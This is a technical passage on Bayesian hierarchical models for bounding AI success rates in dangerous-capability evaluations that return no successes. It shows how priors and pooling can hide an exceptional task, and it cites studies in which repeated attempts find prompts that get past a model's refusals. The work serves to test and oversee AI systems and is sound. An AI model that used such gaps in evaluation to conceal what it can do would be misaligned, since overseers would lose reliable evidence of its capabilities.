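For a task with $n$ failures and no successes, the beta-binomial probability simplifies to

$$P(0 \mid a,b) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}.$$

Every factor is below 1 when $a$ is positive and rises to 1 as $a$ shrinks to zero. So for any $b$, the marginal likelihood of an all-zero suite keeps increasing as $a$ approaches zero, and no pair $(a,b)$ maximizes it. In the limit, the shared distribution puts all its probability on a success rate of exactly zero.

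Empirical Bayes then treats this limit as known, so each task's posterior also collapses onto zero and its upper bound is zero. This happens whether the data are ten failures on each of 20 tasks or one failure on each of two. Matching the mean and variance doesn't help, because both are zero and the formula for $a+b$ divides zero by zero. In practice an optimizer stops short of the limit, so the reported bound depends on the stopping rule. If it stops at $a=0.001$ and $b=1$, the bound for a task with ten failures is below $10^{-23}$.

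A single success changes the answer completely, but the new answer is also wrong. Suppose the system succeeds once in ten attempts at one task and fails the other 190 attempts. One success is no evidence that the tasks differ, so the marginal likelihood is highest when $a+b$ is infinite and every task has a success rate of 1 in 200. Empirical Bayes would therefore give an upper bound of 0.5% for all twenty tasks, including the one that the system completed. The exact upper bound for that task, based only on its own ten attempts, is 39%.

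### The full model: from 1.5% to 13%

A full hierarchical model avoids the collapse because it averages over values of $a$ and $b$. To see what the failures contribute, it helps to write $\mu = a/(a+b)$ for the mean of the shared distribution and $s = a+b$ for its strength. The probability of 200 failures in the 20-by-10 example is then

$$\prod_{i=0}^{9}\left(1-\frac{\mu s}{s+i}\right)^{20}.$$

When $s$ is very large, the shared distribution is so narrow that all tasks have nearly the same rate. Every factor equals $1-\mu$, and the product is $(1-\mu)^{200}$. With a uniform prior on $\mu$, the 95% credible bound on the mean is $1-0.05^{1/201}$, or 1.5%.

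When $s$ is close to zero, the shared distribution has nearly all its probability at the two ends, so the system either always completes a given task or never does. The first failure on a task then shows that the system never completes it, and the other nine add no information. Only the $i=0$ factor differs from 1, so the product is $(1-\mu)^{20}$ and the bound on the mean is $1-0.05^{1/21}$, or 13%. This bound applies to the average success rate over all tasks of this kind, most of them untested, and is the Bayesian counterpart of the 14% confidence bound on the same average. The confidence bound on the average over the 20 tested tasks is still 1.5% in either case.

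Between these extremes, ten failures on one task provide about as much evidence on the mean as $\sum_{i=0}^{9} s/(s+i)$ independent attempts. The table uses several fixed values of $s$ and keeps the uniform prior on $\mu$.

| Strength of the shared distribution, $a+b$ | Independent attempts that ten failures are worth | 95% bound on the mean | 95% bound on one tested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (always or never) | 1.0 | 13.3% | 0 |
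| 1 | 2.9 | 5.0% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Unlimited (identical tasks) | 10 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In the last column, the bound for a tested task never rises above about 2.5%, and for small $s$ it falls well below 1.5%. This is surprising because one would expect partial pooling to give a bound between 1.5% (complete pooling) and 24% (no pooling). With $s=1$ and a low mean, the beta distribution puts most tasks very near zero, a few near one, and hardly any in between. Ten failures nearly rule out the group near one, which leaves mostly success rates very near zero.

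That scarcity of middling rates is an assumption built into the shape of the beta distribution, and twenty zeros cannot confirm it. A system that completes just one of the twenty tasks 20% of the time violates the assumption but could still fail all 200 attempts. A small bound from this model for a specific task should therefore carry little weight until the evaluator has checked for exceptional tasks.

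The failures are weak evidence about which row is right. If the mean is zero, the data have a probability of 1 under every row. Averaged over a uniform prior on the mean, 200 failures have a probability of 1 in 21 if tasks are always-or-never and 1 in 201 if they are identical. Most of this roughly ten-to-one ratio comes from the uniform prior, under which the expected success rate is one half. An evaluator who already believed the mean was about 0.1% would give 200 failures a probability of 98% in the first case and 82% in the second, and would learn almost nothing about $s$.

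Knowledge of the subject can sometimes settle the question. Bayes BATS's *Bayes in STEM Fields*, which is statistics teaching material, mentions a much rarer rat tumor that appeared in none of 460 control animals across six studies. If the tumor rate were the same in every study, the upper bound on the mean rate would be about 0.6%. If each study's rate were either 0% or 100%, the bound would be 35%. That second assumption is absurd for rats, since nobody thinks every animal in an untreated group would develop a rare tumor. It is much less absurd for AI tasks, because Zhou and colleagues often saw models pass every run of a problem or fail every run.

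The range also depends on how the evaluator divides the attempts among tasks. Making five attempts at each of 40 tasks takes the same total number of attempts as the original design and lowers the always-or-never bound from 13% to 7%. With one attempt at each of 200 tasks, $s$ drops out of the formula and the bound on the mean is 1.5% however much the rates vary. However, the evaluator then observes only one failure on each named task.

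### Three hyperpriors for the same 200 failures

Since the data do not determine $s$, the hyperprior has to determine it. Many of the usual "flat" hyperpriors fail because they give an improper posterior, one with infinite area. Stern considers four for the beta-binomial model and finds this problem when the hyperprior is flat on $a$ and $b$, on the mean and $a+b$, or on the logarithms of $a/b$ and $a+b$. In each case the problem occurs at very large $a+b$, where the success rates are nearly identical across tasks. Identical rates always have some likelihood, however small, and these hyperpriors multiply it by an infinite amount of prior weight.

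Stern's fourth choice is the textbook's prior, which is flat on the mean and on $(a+b)^{-1/2}$. It works for the rat data but fails for an all-zero suite, at the other end of the scale, near $s=0$. The prior density of $s=a+b$ is proportional to $s^{-3/2}$, which has an infinite integral near zero. As $s$ approaches zero, every rate becomes either 0 or 1. A rat group with both tumors and healthy animals is impossible under such rates, so the likelihood falls to zero and the posterior stays proper. In an all-zero suite no task has mixed results, so the likelihood approaches $(1-\mu)^{20}$ and the posterior is improper.

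An evaluator might never notice the problem, because common software requires a proper hyperprior. Li approximates the textbook's choice by cutting off $(a+b)^{-1/2}$ at 1,000, which keeps $a+b$ above one millionth. The program would run on a suite with no successes, but the cutoff would determine the answer.

The table compares this version with Li's exponential hyperprior and an intermediate one, which makes the shrinkage weight $(a+b)/(a+b+10)$ uniform between 0 and 1. Every degree of pooling is then equally likely a priori for a task with ten attempts. All three hyperpriors imply a uniform prior on the mean.

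| Hyperprior | 95% bound on the mean | 95% bound on one tested task |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ exponential, each with mean 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Shrinkage weight uniform | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Flat on $(a+b)^{-1/2}$ up to 1,000 | 13% | Effectively 0 |

The bound on the mean varies by a factor of nine, across almost the whole range that the model allows. The exponential hyperprior, which Li presents as diffuse, gives $a+b$ a prior average of 2,000 attempts. Each of its two distributions is wide, but together they amount to complete pooling for a suite with ten attempts per task. In the rat data, the tumor counts were informative enough to outweigh the same hyperprior and bring $a+b$ to about 24, but two hundred failures are not enough to outweigh it.

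Asked about the rat example, Gelman (2015) says he is no longer happy with noninformative priors, partly because flat priors leave the variation between groups poorly determined when there are few groups. In his view, "specifying weak prior information is better than specifying nothing at all". This advice is harder to ignore when there are no successes, because the evaluator must either state an assumption about $a+b$ or let the software supply one.

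Of the three, the uniform shrinkage weight is the most defensible default because it does not commit to either extreme. Its 4.9% figure still reflects the hyperprior as much as the system. A safety claim that needs the bound on untested tasks to hold however the rates vary should use 13%.

### Evidence from AI benchmarks

Hierarchical models of AI test results can also go wrong with plentiful data if the prior is strong enough. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) simulates two models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. On the smallest task, model B's true accuracy is 2.5 percentage points higher than model A's, and B answers 115 questions correctly while A answers 100. Their scores on the other two tasks are identical. Resampling the test data gives a 95% interval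 for the difference in average accuracy that includes zero. A beta-binomial model gives an interval of 0.3 to 2.1 points in B's favor, which Longjohn and colleagues present as the correct conclusion.

However, the priors alone would have produced that conclusion. Each carried as much weight as about 4,000 attempts, centered on 50% accuracy for A and 52.5% for B. If both models had answered exactly half the questions correctly on every task, the same priors would still have favored B by about 1.2 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The simulation shows how a hierarchical model can stabilize the estimate for a small task, but it is not evidence that the model can identify the better system.

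Better evidence comes from studies that fit the shared distribution to a few attempts and check its predictions against many more. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predicted pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, which matters for misuse because an attacker can keep trying. They used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, drawn from programming contests, competition mathematics and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that tests whether attacks can get past a model's safeguards. They predicted pass@k from a small part of these records, for $k$ between 10 and 1,000 and for three to six models per dataset.

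Maximizing the beta-binomial likelihood gave predictions closer to the full records than two other methods did, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of theirs. One of these methods extrapolated a straight line on logarithmic axes and sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems. The other, an earlier method, sorted observed success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution and consistently predicted too few solutions at large $k$.

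The method gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. Kazdan and colleagues show why this can help, using an artificial suite in which the model solves half the problems 30% of the time and can never solve the rest. Spreading attempts evenly leaves too few on the unsolved problems to distinguish impossible ones from hard ones, so the prediction is too high. When no attempt in a suite succeeds, every problem is tied on successes, so the rule also spreads attempts evenly and has no advantage. The study's records of 10,000 attempts cannot measure success rates much below one in 10,000, which limits what it could check.

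In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested a similar approach on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts per task. Eighty of the pairs came from four mathematics competitions of 30 tasks each, and twenty from five other competitions of 30 to 53 tasks. The remaining four used 3,600 graduate-level questions. Tironi and colleagues allowed the shared distribution to be a mixture of up to four betas, but a single beta scored best in 95% of the fits on a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity.

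The table gives the average error, in percentage points, when estimating the share of tasks solved at least once in 60 attempts. The raw-rate method treats each task's observed success rate as its true rate. The direct method gives an unbiased estimate but needs at least 60 attempts per task.

| Benchmarks | Attempts per task | Raw rates | Fitted beta | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mathematics collection | 5 | 12.3 | 4.6 | – |
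| | 60 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Second mathematics collection | 5 | 8.8 | 3.8 | – |
| | 60 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Graduate-level questions | 5 | 17.9 | 1.6 | – |
| | 60 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With five attempts, the fitted distribution cut the error by more than half in every collection. Raw rates do badly because they imply that a task with no successes in five attempts is impossible, when the model may well solve it within 60. With the target of 60 attempts, the direct estimate was the most accurate in every collection, and on the mathematics benchmarks even the raw rates were slightly more accurate than the fitted beta. Tironi and colleagues recommend the direct estimate when there are enough attempts, and the fitted distribution for extrapolating to more attempts than were made.

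They also computed three 95% intervals for each of 20 models on one 30-task competition, using five attempts per task. All 60 intervals contained the value from the full 80 attempts. This test is weaker than it sounds because the intervals allowed for the choice of tasks, which made them 25 to 30 points wide on average, while the value they had to contain came from the same 30 tasks.

These results support the beta-binomial model for benchmarks on which models succeed at some tasks and fail at others. The counts on those benchmarks show how widely success rates vary, and a fitted beta distribution describes that variation well enough to predict new attempts. When a system fails every attempt in a suite, the counts don't show how its success rates vary. The interval formula that Tironi and colleagues use also doesn't apply, because it requires the best fit to lie inside the range of possible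 parameters, and with no successes the best fit lies on the edge, at a mean of zero. The fitted model would predict that the system solves no tasks, however many attempts it makes.

If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, the share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to $k^{-a}$. An attacker's prospects over many attempts therefore depend on $a$, but the observed failures only push the estimate of $a$ toward zero and don't determine its value.

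The benchmarks can supply a value for the strength $a+b$, taken from a related suite on which the system sometimes succeeds. For example, Zhou and colleagues saw either five passes or five failures on 80% of programming problems. A beta distribution with a mean of one half reproduces that share when $a+b$ is about 0.25. If dangerous tasks were equally all-or-nothing, 200 failures would give an upper bound of about 9% on the mean, much closer to 13% than to 1.5%.

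The same strength would also give each tested task a bound of about 0.005%, which ten failures alone could not support. That bound depends on the programming problems and the dangerous tasks having the same pattern of very low success rates, and five runs per problem are too few to reveal that pattern. Borrowing the strength is reasonable for the bound on the mean, where it makes the evaluator more cautious. For a named task it makes the evaluator less cautious, so it needs a track record of long runs on comparable tasks, just as a lump of prior probability near zero does.

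## Adding difficulty, domain and model to the hierarchy

The beta-binomial model treats every task in a suite as exchangeable, even when the evaluator knows that two tasks come from different domains or that older systems have solved only one of them. A logistic hierarchical model can use this information, but when a system fails every attempt in the suite, the prior still determines the upper bound. A prior that looks vague on the model's log-odds scale can then give a very low bound.

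### Success as a sum of effects

The model adds effects on the log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so that the probability of success never falls below 0 or rises above 1. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2, 1% has −4.6, and 0.1% has −6.9. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose AI system $i$ attempts task $j$, which belongs to domain $d(j)$, under setup $k$. The setup covers the token budget, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software that runs a language model as an agent. One reasonable model for a dangerous-capability suite is

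$$y_{ijk} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{ijk},\,p_{ijk}), \qquad \ln\frac{p_{ijk}}{1-p_{ijk}} = \alpha + \theta_i - \beta_j + \delta_{d(j)} + \kappa_k .$$

Here $\alpha$ is an overall average. The abilities $\theta_i$ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown standard deviation, which the evaluator estimates along with the other parameters. The difficulties, domain effects and setup effects each have their own such distribution. Each standard deviation controls how strongly its term is pooled, from complete pooling when it is near zero to almost none when it is very large.

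| Term | What it lets the evaluator borrow |
|---|---|
| Ability, $\theta_i$ | The same system's results on other tasks |
| Difficulty, $\beta_j$ | Other systems' results on the same task |
| Domain, $\delta_{d(j)}$ | Results on other tasks in the domain, which also apply to a task nobody has run |
| Setup, $\kappa_k$ | How much a larger budget or a better scaffold helped on other tasks |

All this borrowing assumes that the effects add. If a larger budget raises the log-odds by 1 on average, the model applies the same increase to every system and every task. An evaluator who doubts this can add interaction terms, such as a separate effect for each pair of task and setup, but estimating them requires much more data.

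### Item response theory

With only ability and difficulty, the log-odds of success are $\theta_i - \beta_j$. This is the simplest model in item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. A system has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) gives the usual reason for applying the theory to language models, which is that an average score on part of a benchmark depends on how hard that part is. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab cautions that the "ability" estimated from an agent benchmark describes the model and scaffold together.

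Modeling difficulty helps with upper bounds because failures on an easy task are also evidence against success on harder ones. Suppose earlier systems' results show that task B is harder than task A by 2 units of log-odds. If a new system fails task A ten times, the upper bound on its success rate there is 26%, or log-odds of −1.05. Subtracting 2 gives −3.05, so the bound on task B is 4.5%, even though the system never attempted it. Inference from hard tasks to easy ones is much weaker. Ten failures on task B alone would give a bound of 72% on task A.

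This depends on the new system finding the same tasks hard as the earlier systems did. Some evidence on this comes from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which fits a larger version of the model to 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 language models (counting each reasoning-effort setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. Differences in difficulty between tasks in the same benchmark accounted for about 33% of the variance, differences between benchmarks for 26%, and overall differences between models for only 3%. Particular models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks accounted for about 0.4%, while the corresponding share for scaffolds was 5%.

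The order of tasks by difficulty seems to carry over better from one model to another than from one scaffold to another. The 0.4% is uncertain because about a third of the task-model pairs had only one run. It also comes from ordinary benchmarks with plenty of successes. An evaluator could still reasonably borrow difficulty estimates from older models tested with the same scaffold, but should be more reluctant to do so when the scaffold is new.

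Difficulty estimates are much harder to borrow for the tasks that matter most. If no system has solved a task, the results set no upper limit on its difficulty, so the estimate comes from the prior and from other tasks in its domain. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* trains a model to predict a question's difficulty from its content, which could in principle supply the missing estimates. But that model learns from questions whose difficulty is already known, and a suite of unsolved dangerous tasks may fall well outside the range of those questions.

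### What a prior on the log-odds implies

If $\eta$ is the log-odds of success on one task, the likelihood of $n$ failures is $(1+e^{\eta})^{-n}$, which rises toward 1 as $\eta$ falls, so no finite value maximizes it. Statisticians call this problem separation, and it arises whenever a term in a logistic model perfectly predicts the outcome. A system with no successes has an estimated ability of minus infinity, and a task with no successes has an estimated difficulty of infinity. Software that fits the model without a prior usually stops at a large negative $\eta$ and reports an enormous standard error.

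A normal prior on $\eta$ fixes this, but its width then largely determines the bound. Researchers commonly use a standard deviation of 1.5, which they describe as weakly informative. For example, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, uses it for the effects in its logistic models. A standard deviation of 10 seems to assume even less, since it allows almost any value. The table gives the resulting 95% credible bounds for a single task, with all the priors centered on a success rate of 50%.

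| Prior on the log-odds | Prior probability of a success rate below 1% | Bound after 10 failures | Bound after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(0, 1.5²) | 0.1% | 26% | 4.2% |
| Normal(0, 10²) | 32% | 5.7% | 0.64% |
| Normal(0, 100²) | 48% | 0.013% | 0.0014% |

Widening the prior lowers the bound. Like the near-Haldane prior, a very wide prior on the log-odds puts most of its probability on success rates very near 0 or very near 1, and the failures rule out only the rates near 1. In the limit, the prior becomes Haldane's, which gives no bound.

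The narrow prior errs in the other direction, toward bounds that are too high, which is the better error for an inability argument. It puts 95% of its probability on success rates between 5% and 95%, an odd assumption for a dangerous task that the system may be unable to do. After ten failures, its bound happens to match the exact confidence bound. After 100 failures, its bound is 4.2%, compared with 2.9% under a uniform prior on the success rate.

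A suite needs two such choices, one for the average log-odds and one for how much the tasks differ. The next table again uses the 20 tasks with ten failures each, with a Normal(0, 1.5²) prior on the average.

| Standard deviation between tasks, in log-odds | 95% bound on a tested task | 95% bound on an untested task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical tasks) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 15% |
| No pooling, each task with its own Normal(0, 1.5²) prior | 26% | 92% |

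The middle row is the most realistic. The variance shares in Hardy and colleagues' analysis imply a standard deviation of about 2.1 between tasks in one benchmark, if the residual variance is the logistic model's fixed value of $\pi^2/3$. The bounds in that row also depend on the prior for the average. Widening that prior to Normal(0, 10²) lowers them from 5.1% and 15% to about 0.2% and 0.3% with the same data. An evaluator can detect this problem before the test by drawing success rates from the prior and looking at them as percentages.

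### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most detailed proposal for using these models in AI testing. It presents a method and a software package for fitting them, with three worked examples.

In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, getting 47% and 84% right respectively. Averaging all the answers together would give about 78%, because there were five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domain scores. The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the four benchmarks that make up those domains. The differences are similar to those found with ordinary significance tests.

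The third is closest to a dangerous-capability test. Four language models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task in each condition. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A plain logistic model fitted this pattern poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues drew the success rate on each task from a beta distribution whose mean came from the logistic formula. This combined model predicted the data better on a standard criterion, and they recommend it for agent evaluations generally.

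They also say that the approach gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but the examples test this claim only weakly. GAIA had ten attempts per task but 11,650 in all, including many successes that could be used to estimate how tasks and models vary. None of the examples compares estimates from a small sample with those from a much larger one, and none involves a suite with no successes.

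In the first example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains has 95% of its probability below 0.2. Coding and reasoning differed by 1.8 units of log-odds, and thousands of answers easily overrode the prior. If an evaluator used the same prior for the variation between tasks in an all-zero suite, the data would not override it, and the result would be close to complete pooling, as in the top row of the last table.

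Luettgau and colleagues also argue that safety decision rules should be based on probabilities rather than on comparing a single score with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 25% correct on a benchmark, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky, especially when both scores are uncertain.

This is an improvement, but when there are no successes, much of the arbitrariness moves to the choice of prior. Suppose the developer must act if there is more than a 5% probability that the success rate on a task exceeds 25%. After ten failures, that probability is 5.9% under Normal(0, 1.5²) and 0.2% under Normal(0, 10²), so the developer must act only under the first prior. A probability rule therefore needs to specify the prior, or at least the range of priors under which the result must hold.

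### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has recommended similar statistical models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. In a dangerous-capability suite, these correspond to average performance on the tested tasks and on all tasks of the same kind.

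According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the textbook standard error is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. A logistic model with a random effect for each question gives a narrower interval for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions. Some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed questions, but not after the analysis accounted for the choice of questions.

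The difficulty of GPQA questions for language models was only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. An evaluator who estimates the difficulty of an unsolved task from expert opinion should therefore give that difficulty a wide prior.

The variation in difficulty between tasks can differ between two domains with the same average score, so an estimate of it from one domain may not suit another. In BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged about 83% on both a set of problems about reading tables and a set about logical fallacies. On the table problems, they were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. The logical fallacy questions differed less in difficulty, and the models were less consistent on each one.

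### Five laboratory tasks

A biosecurity trial provides a rare comparison of pooled and unpooled statistical models on a dangerous capability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to internet access alone or internet access plus language models. The participants spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 participants with language models and 5 of the 76 without them completed the three core tasks.

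With so few successes, the separate estimates were imprecise. On the RNA measurement task, for example, the group with language models succeeded 1.6 times as often as the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 4.4. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted four Bayesian logistic models after the trial. Two treated the tasks as unrelated and two partially pooled them. Only one model in each pair included an effect for each participant's skill.

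The pooled model with participant effects was chosen because it predicted left-out results best. Under this model, access to language models multiplies the success rate on a new task of the same type by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Since 2.5% of the probability lies above 2.62, that value is a 97.5% upper bound.

The data strongly supported adding participant effects but gave very little support for pooling the tasks. Participant effects improved the prediction score by about 54 points and pooling improved it by about 2, with a standard error of around 16 on each score. Five tasks provide little information about how the benefit of language models varies from task to task, so the 2.62 depends partly on the prior for that variation, which the paper describes only as weakly informative. The overall estimate was similar under all four models, but the estimates for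 individual tasks differed.

The bound is also limited because its target quantity describes a typical task, while someone trying to make a virus might get most of the benefit on the one step where language models help most. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

Hierarchical models make it easy to combine thousands of results, and the total can give a misleading impression of how much an evaluator has learned. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why with a formula for the variance of an average score. If an evaluator samples $M$ tasks and runs each one $N$ times, the variance is

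$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{MN},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and $E[p(1-p)]$ is the average variance of a single run. More runs shrink only the second part.

In their simulated example, 20 tasks have success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and each task gets 20 runs. The average score is 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. Even with unlimited runs, the expected standard error would be about 6.5 points, because there would still be only 20 tasks.

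This applies when the target is performance on other tasks. More runs are enough to estimate the average over the same 20 tasks. The formula doesn't help with a suite where every score is zero, because it gives an error of zero, as the textbook error bar does.

Adding tasks has a similar limit. Hardy and colleagues measured how reliably each of their nine benchmarks ranks the underlying language models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by no more than about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Likewise, adding tasks to a dangerous-capability suite run under a single setup can't show what a different scaffold would do, so the effect of an attacker's scaffold has to come from the prior or from other tests.

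### Results with nothing in common

The same paper identifies a comparison that no amount of pooling makes possible. Suppose one laboratory tests system X on its own suite and another tests system Y on a different suite, with no systems or tasks in common between the laboratories. X succeeds half the time and Y about 2% of the time, a gap of roughly 4 units of log-odds. Y may be the weaker system, or its suite may be harder. Adding any constant to both Y's ability and the difficulty of every task in its suite leaves all the predicted success rates unchanged, so the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

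A hierarchical model will still produce an answer, because the prior determines how the gap is divided between ability and difficulty. If abilities and average suite difficulties have equal prior variances, the model attributes half the gap to Y's lower ability. If the variances have the ratio that Hardy and colleagues found between models and benchmarks, it attributes only about a tenth. They write that regularization by the prior "does not create evidence for disconnected contrasts". Their analysis avoids the problem because nine of the models ran on every benchmark and some scaffolds were shared.

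A developer can easily create this situation by accident if it writes a secret suite and runs only its newest system on it, because nothing then links the suite to earlier results. Running a few older systems on the suite creates a link, but a weak one if they also fail every task, since the likelihood then sets no upper limit on the suite's difficulty. The suite needs some easier tasks that the older systems sometimes complete.

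## Checking whether pooling hides an exceptional task

An exceptional task is one on which the system's success rate is far above its rate on the other tasks in the pool. Missing such a task is the most dangerous error pooling can cause in an inability argument, because a single dangerous task that the system can do may be enough to cause harm. If every attempt at the task fails, evaluators can't identify it from the results. They can still choose statistical models that limit how much pooling understates the task's success rate, and they can measure beforehand how often a given statistical model would miss such a task.

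### Two systems with the same 200 failures

In the running example, a system that completes one task 20% of the time and can never do the other nineteen has an 11% chance of failing all 200 attempts. If it does, the pooled upper bound of 1.5% holds for its average success rate of 1%, but not for its 20% success rate on that one task.

A second system, with a 1% success rate on every task, is about as likely as the first to fail every time (13%), so the failures barely help distinguish the two. An attacker would notice the difference quickly, because with ten more attempts at its best task, the first system has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10% for the second.

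The table varies the success rate on the exceptional task and keeps the other nineteen at zero. The last column gives the number of attempts per task needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Rate on the exceptional task | Average over 20 tasks | Chance that all 200 attempts fail | Attempts per task needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 82% | 149 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 35% | 29 |
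| 20% | 1% | 11% | 14 |

In every row, the 1.5% bound holds for the average success rate but not for the exceptional task. Reliably finding a task with a 20% success rate takes 280 attempts across the whole suite, not many more than 200. Finding one with a 5% success rate takes 1,180, because the evaluator doesn't know which task is exceptional and has to run every task 59 times.

### How pooling shrinks a success

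The exceptional task will often produce some successes. For example, at a success rate of 20%, the chance of exactly three successes in ten attempts is about one in five. Pooling can then hide the task in a different way, by pulling its estimated success rate down toward those of the nineteen failed tasks.

How far it falls depends on the prior strength. Beta(0.1, 9.9) and Beta(1, 99) both have a mean of 1%, but the first is worth 10 attempts and the second 100. After three successes in ten attempts, the posterior means are

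$$\frac{0.1+3}{10+10} = 15.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1+3}{100+10} = 3.6\%.$$

The corresponding 95% bounds are about 30% and 7%. The task's results alone give an exact bound of 61%. A system with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 3% of the time, so the upper bound from the stronger prior conflicts with the task's own results.

The other nineteen tasks do little to distinguish the priors, since their 190 failures have a probability of 25% under the weaker prior and 16% under the stronger one. The three successes are much more informative because they are about eight times as likely under the weaker prior. A full hierarchical model, which estimates the pooling strength from the data, would therefore shift toward weaker pooling, but a model with the strength fixed in advance would not.

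Three successes show that the system can do the task. Readers can't see this if a report gives only the shrunken estimate of 3.6%, so the raw count should appear beside every pooled estimate.

### The highest rate in the suite

With independent priors, the probability that all 20 success rates lie below $u$ is the product of the 20 separate probabilities. Under a uniform prior and ten failures per task, the bound on the highest rate therefore solves

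$$\left[1-(1-u)^{11}\right]^{20} = 0.95,$$

which gives 42%, compared with 24% for each task. The gap depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior for the tasks | 95% bound on one named task | 95% bound on the highest of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 24% | 42% |
| Independent, Beta(1, 49) | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| Independent, half the probability at exactly zero and half uniform | 4.5% | 27% |
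| One shared rate (complete pooling) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The second and third priors give similar bounds for a named task, but their bounds on the highest rate differ by a factor of almost three. The prior with a lump at zero leaves each task a small chance of being quite achievable, and over 20 tasks those chances add up. Complete pooling gives the same bound for a named task as for the highest rate because it assumes that no task can be exceptional.

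A bound on a new task can mislead even more. Suppose that the system either always completes a task or never does, and that the share of tasks it always completes has a uniform prior. After failures on 20 tasks, the posterior probability that it always completes the next one is 1/22, or 4.5%. The remaining 95.5% is at a success rate of zero, so the 95% upper bound for a new task is zero. Yet an attacker who could choose among ten new targets would have a 32% chance of finding at least one that the system always completes. With 17 failed tasks instead of 20, the probability for the next task would be 1/19, just over 5%, and the bound would be 100%. When success rates may be all-or-nothing, the evaluator should report the probability that the system always completes a new task, because the bound shows only whether that probability exceeds 5%.

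Kher and colleagues calculated posteriors for the worst case on real benchmarks, using a separate beta prior for each prompt. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, they measured how often OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refused each of 100 prompts, so the worst case was the lowest refusal rate. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time. Yet there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, in which case an attacker using that prompt would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt.

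Their results on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, were the opposite. In a single run that used the model's most likely output at each step, GPT-5.4 mini failed 4 of 15 tasks. In repeated runs with random sampling, it completed two of those four at least 10 times out of 15. The posterior gave a 90% probability that the success rate on even the hardest task was at least 3%. Interpreting the four failures as inability would have been wrong for two of the tasks and probably for all four.

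With independent priors, the bound on the highest success rate rises with the number of tasks, even though a longer list of failures is no evidence of capability. After ten failures per task and a uniform prior, the bound is 24% for one task, 42% for 20 tasks and 50% for 100. Kher and colleagues name independence as a limitation and suggest hierarchical modeling as future work. The hierarchical calculation would be simple. A program would repeatedly draw the shared distribution from its posterior, draw all 20 success rates given that distribution, and record the largest. The resulting bound would be only as reliable as the assumptions about how much tasks vary, which cannot be checked when every attempt has failed.

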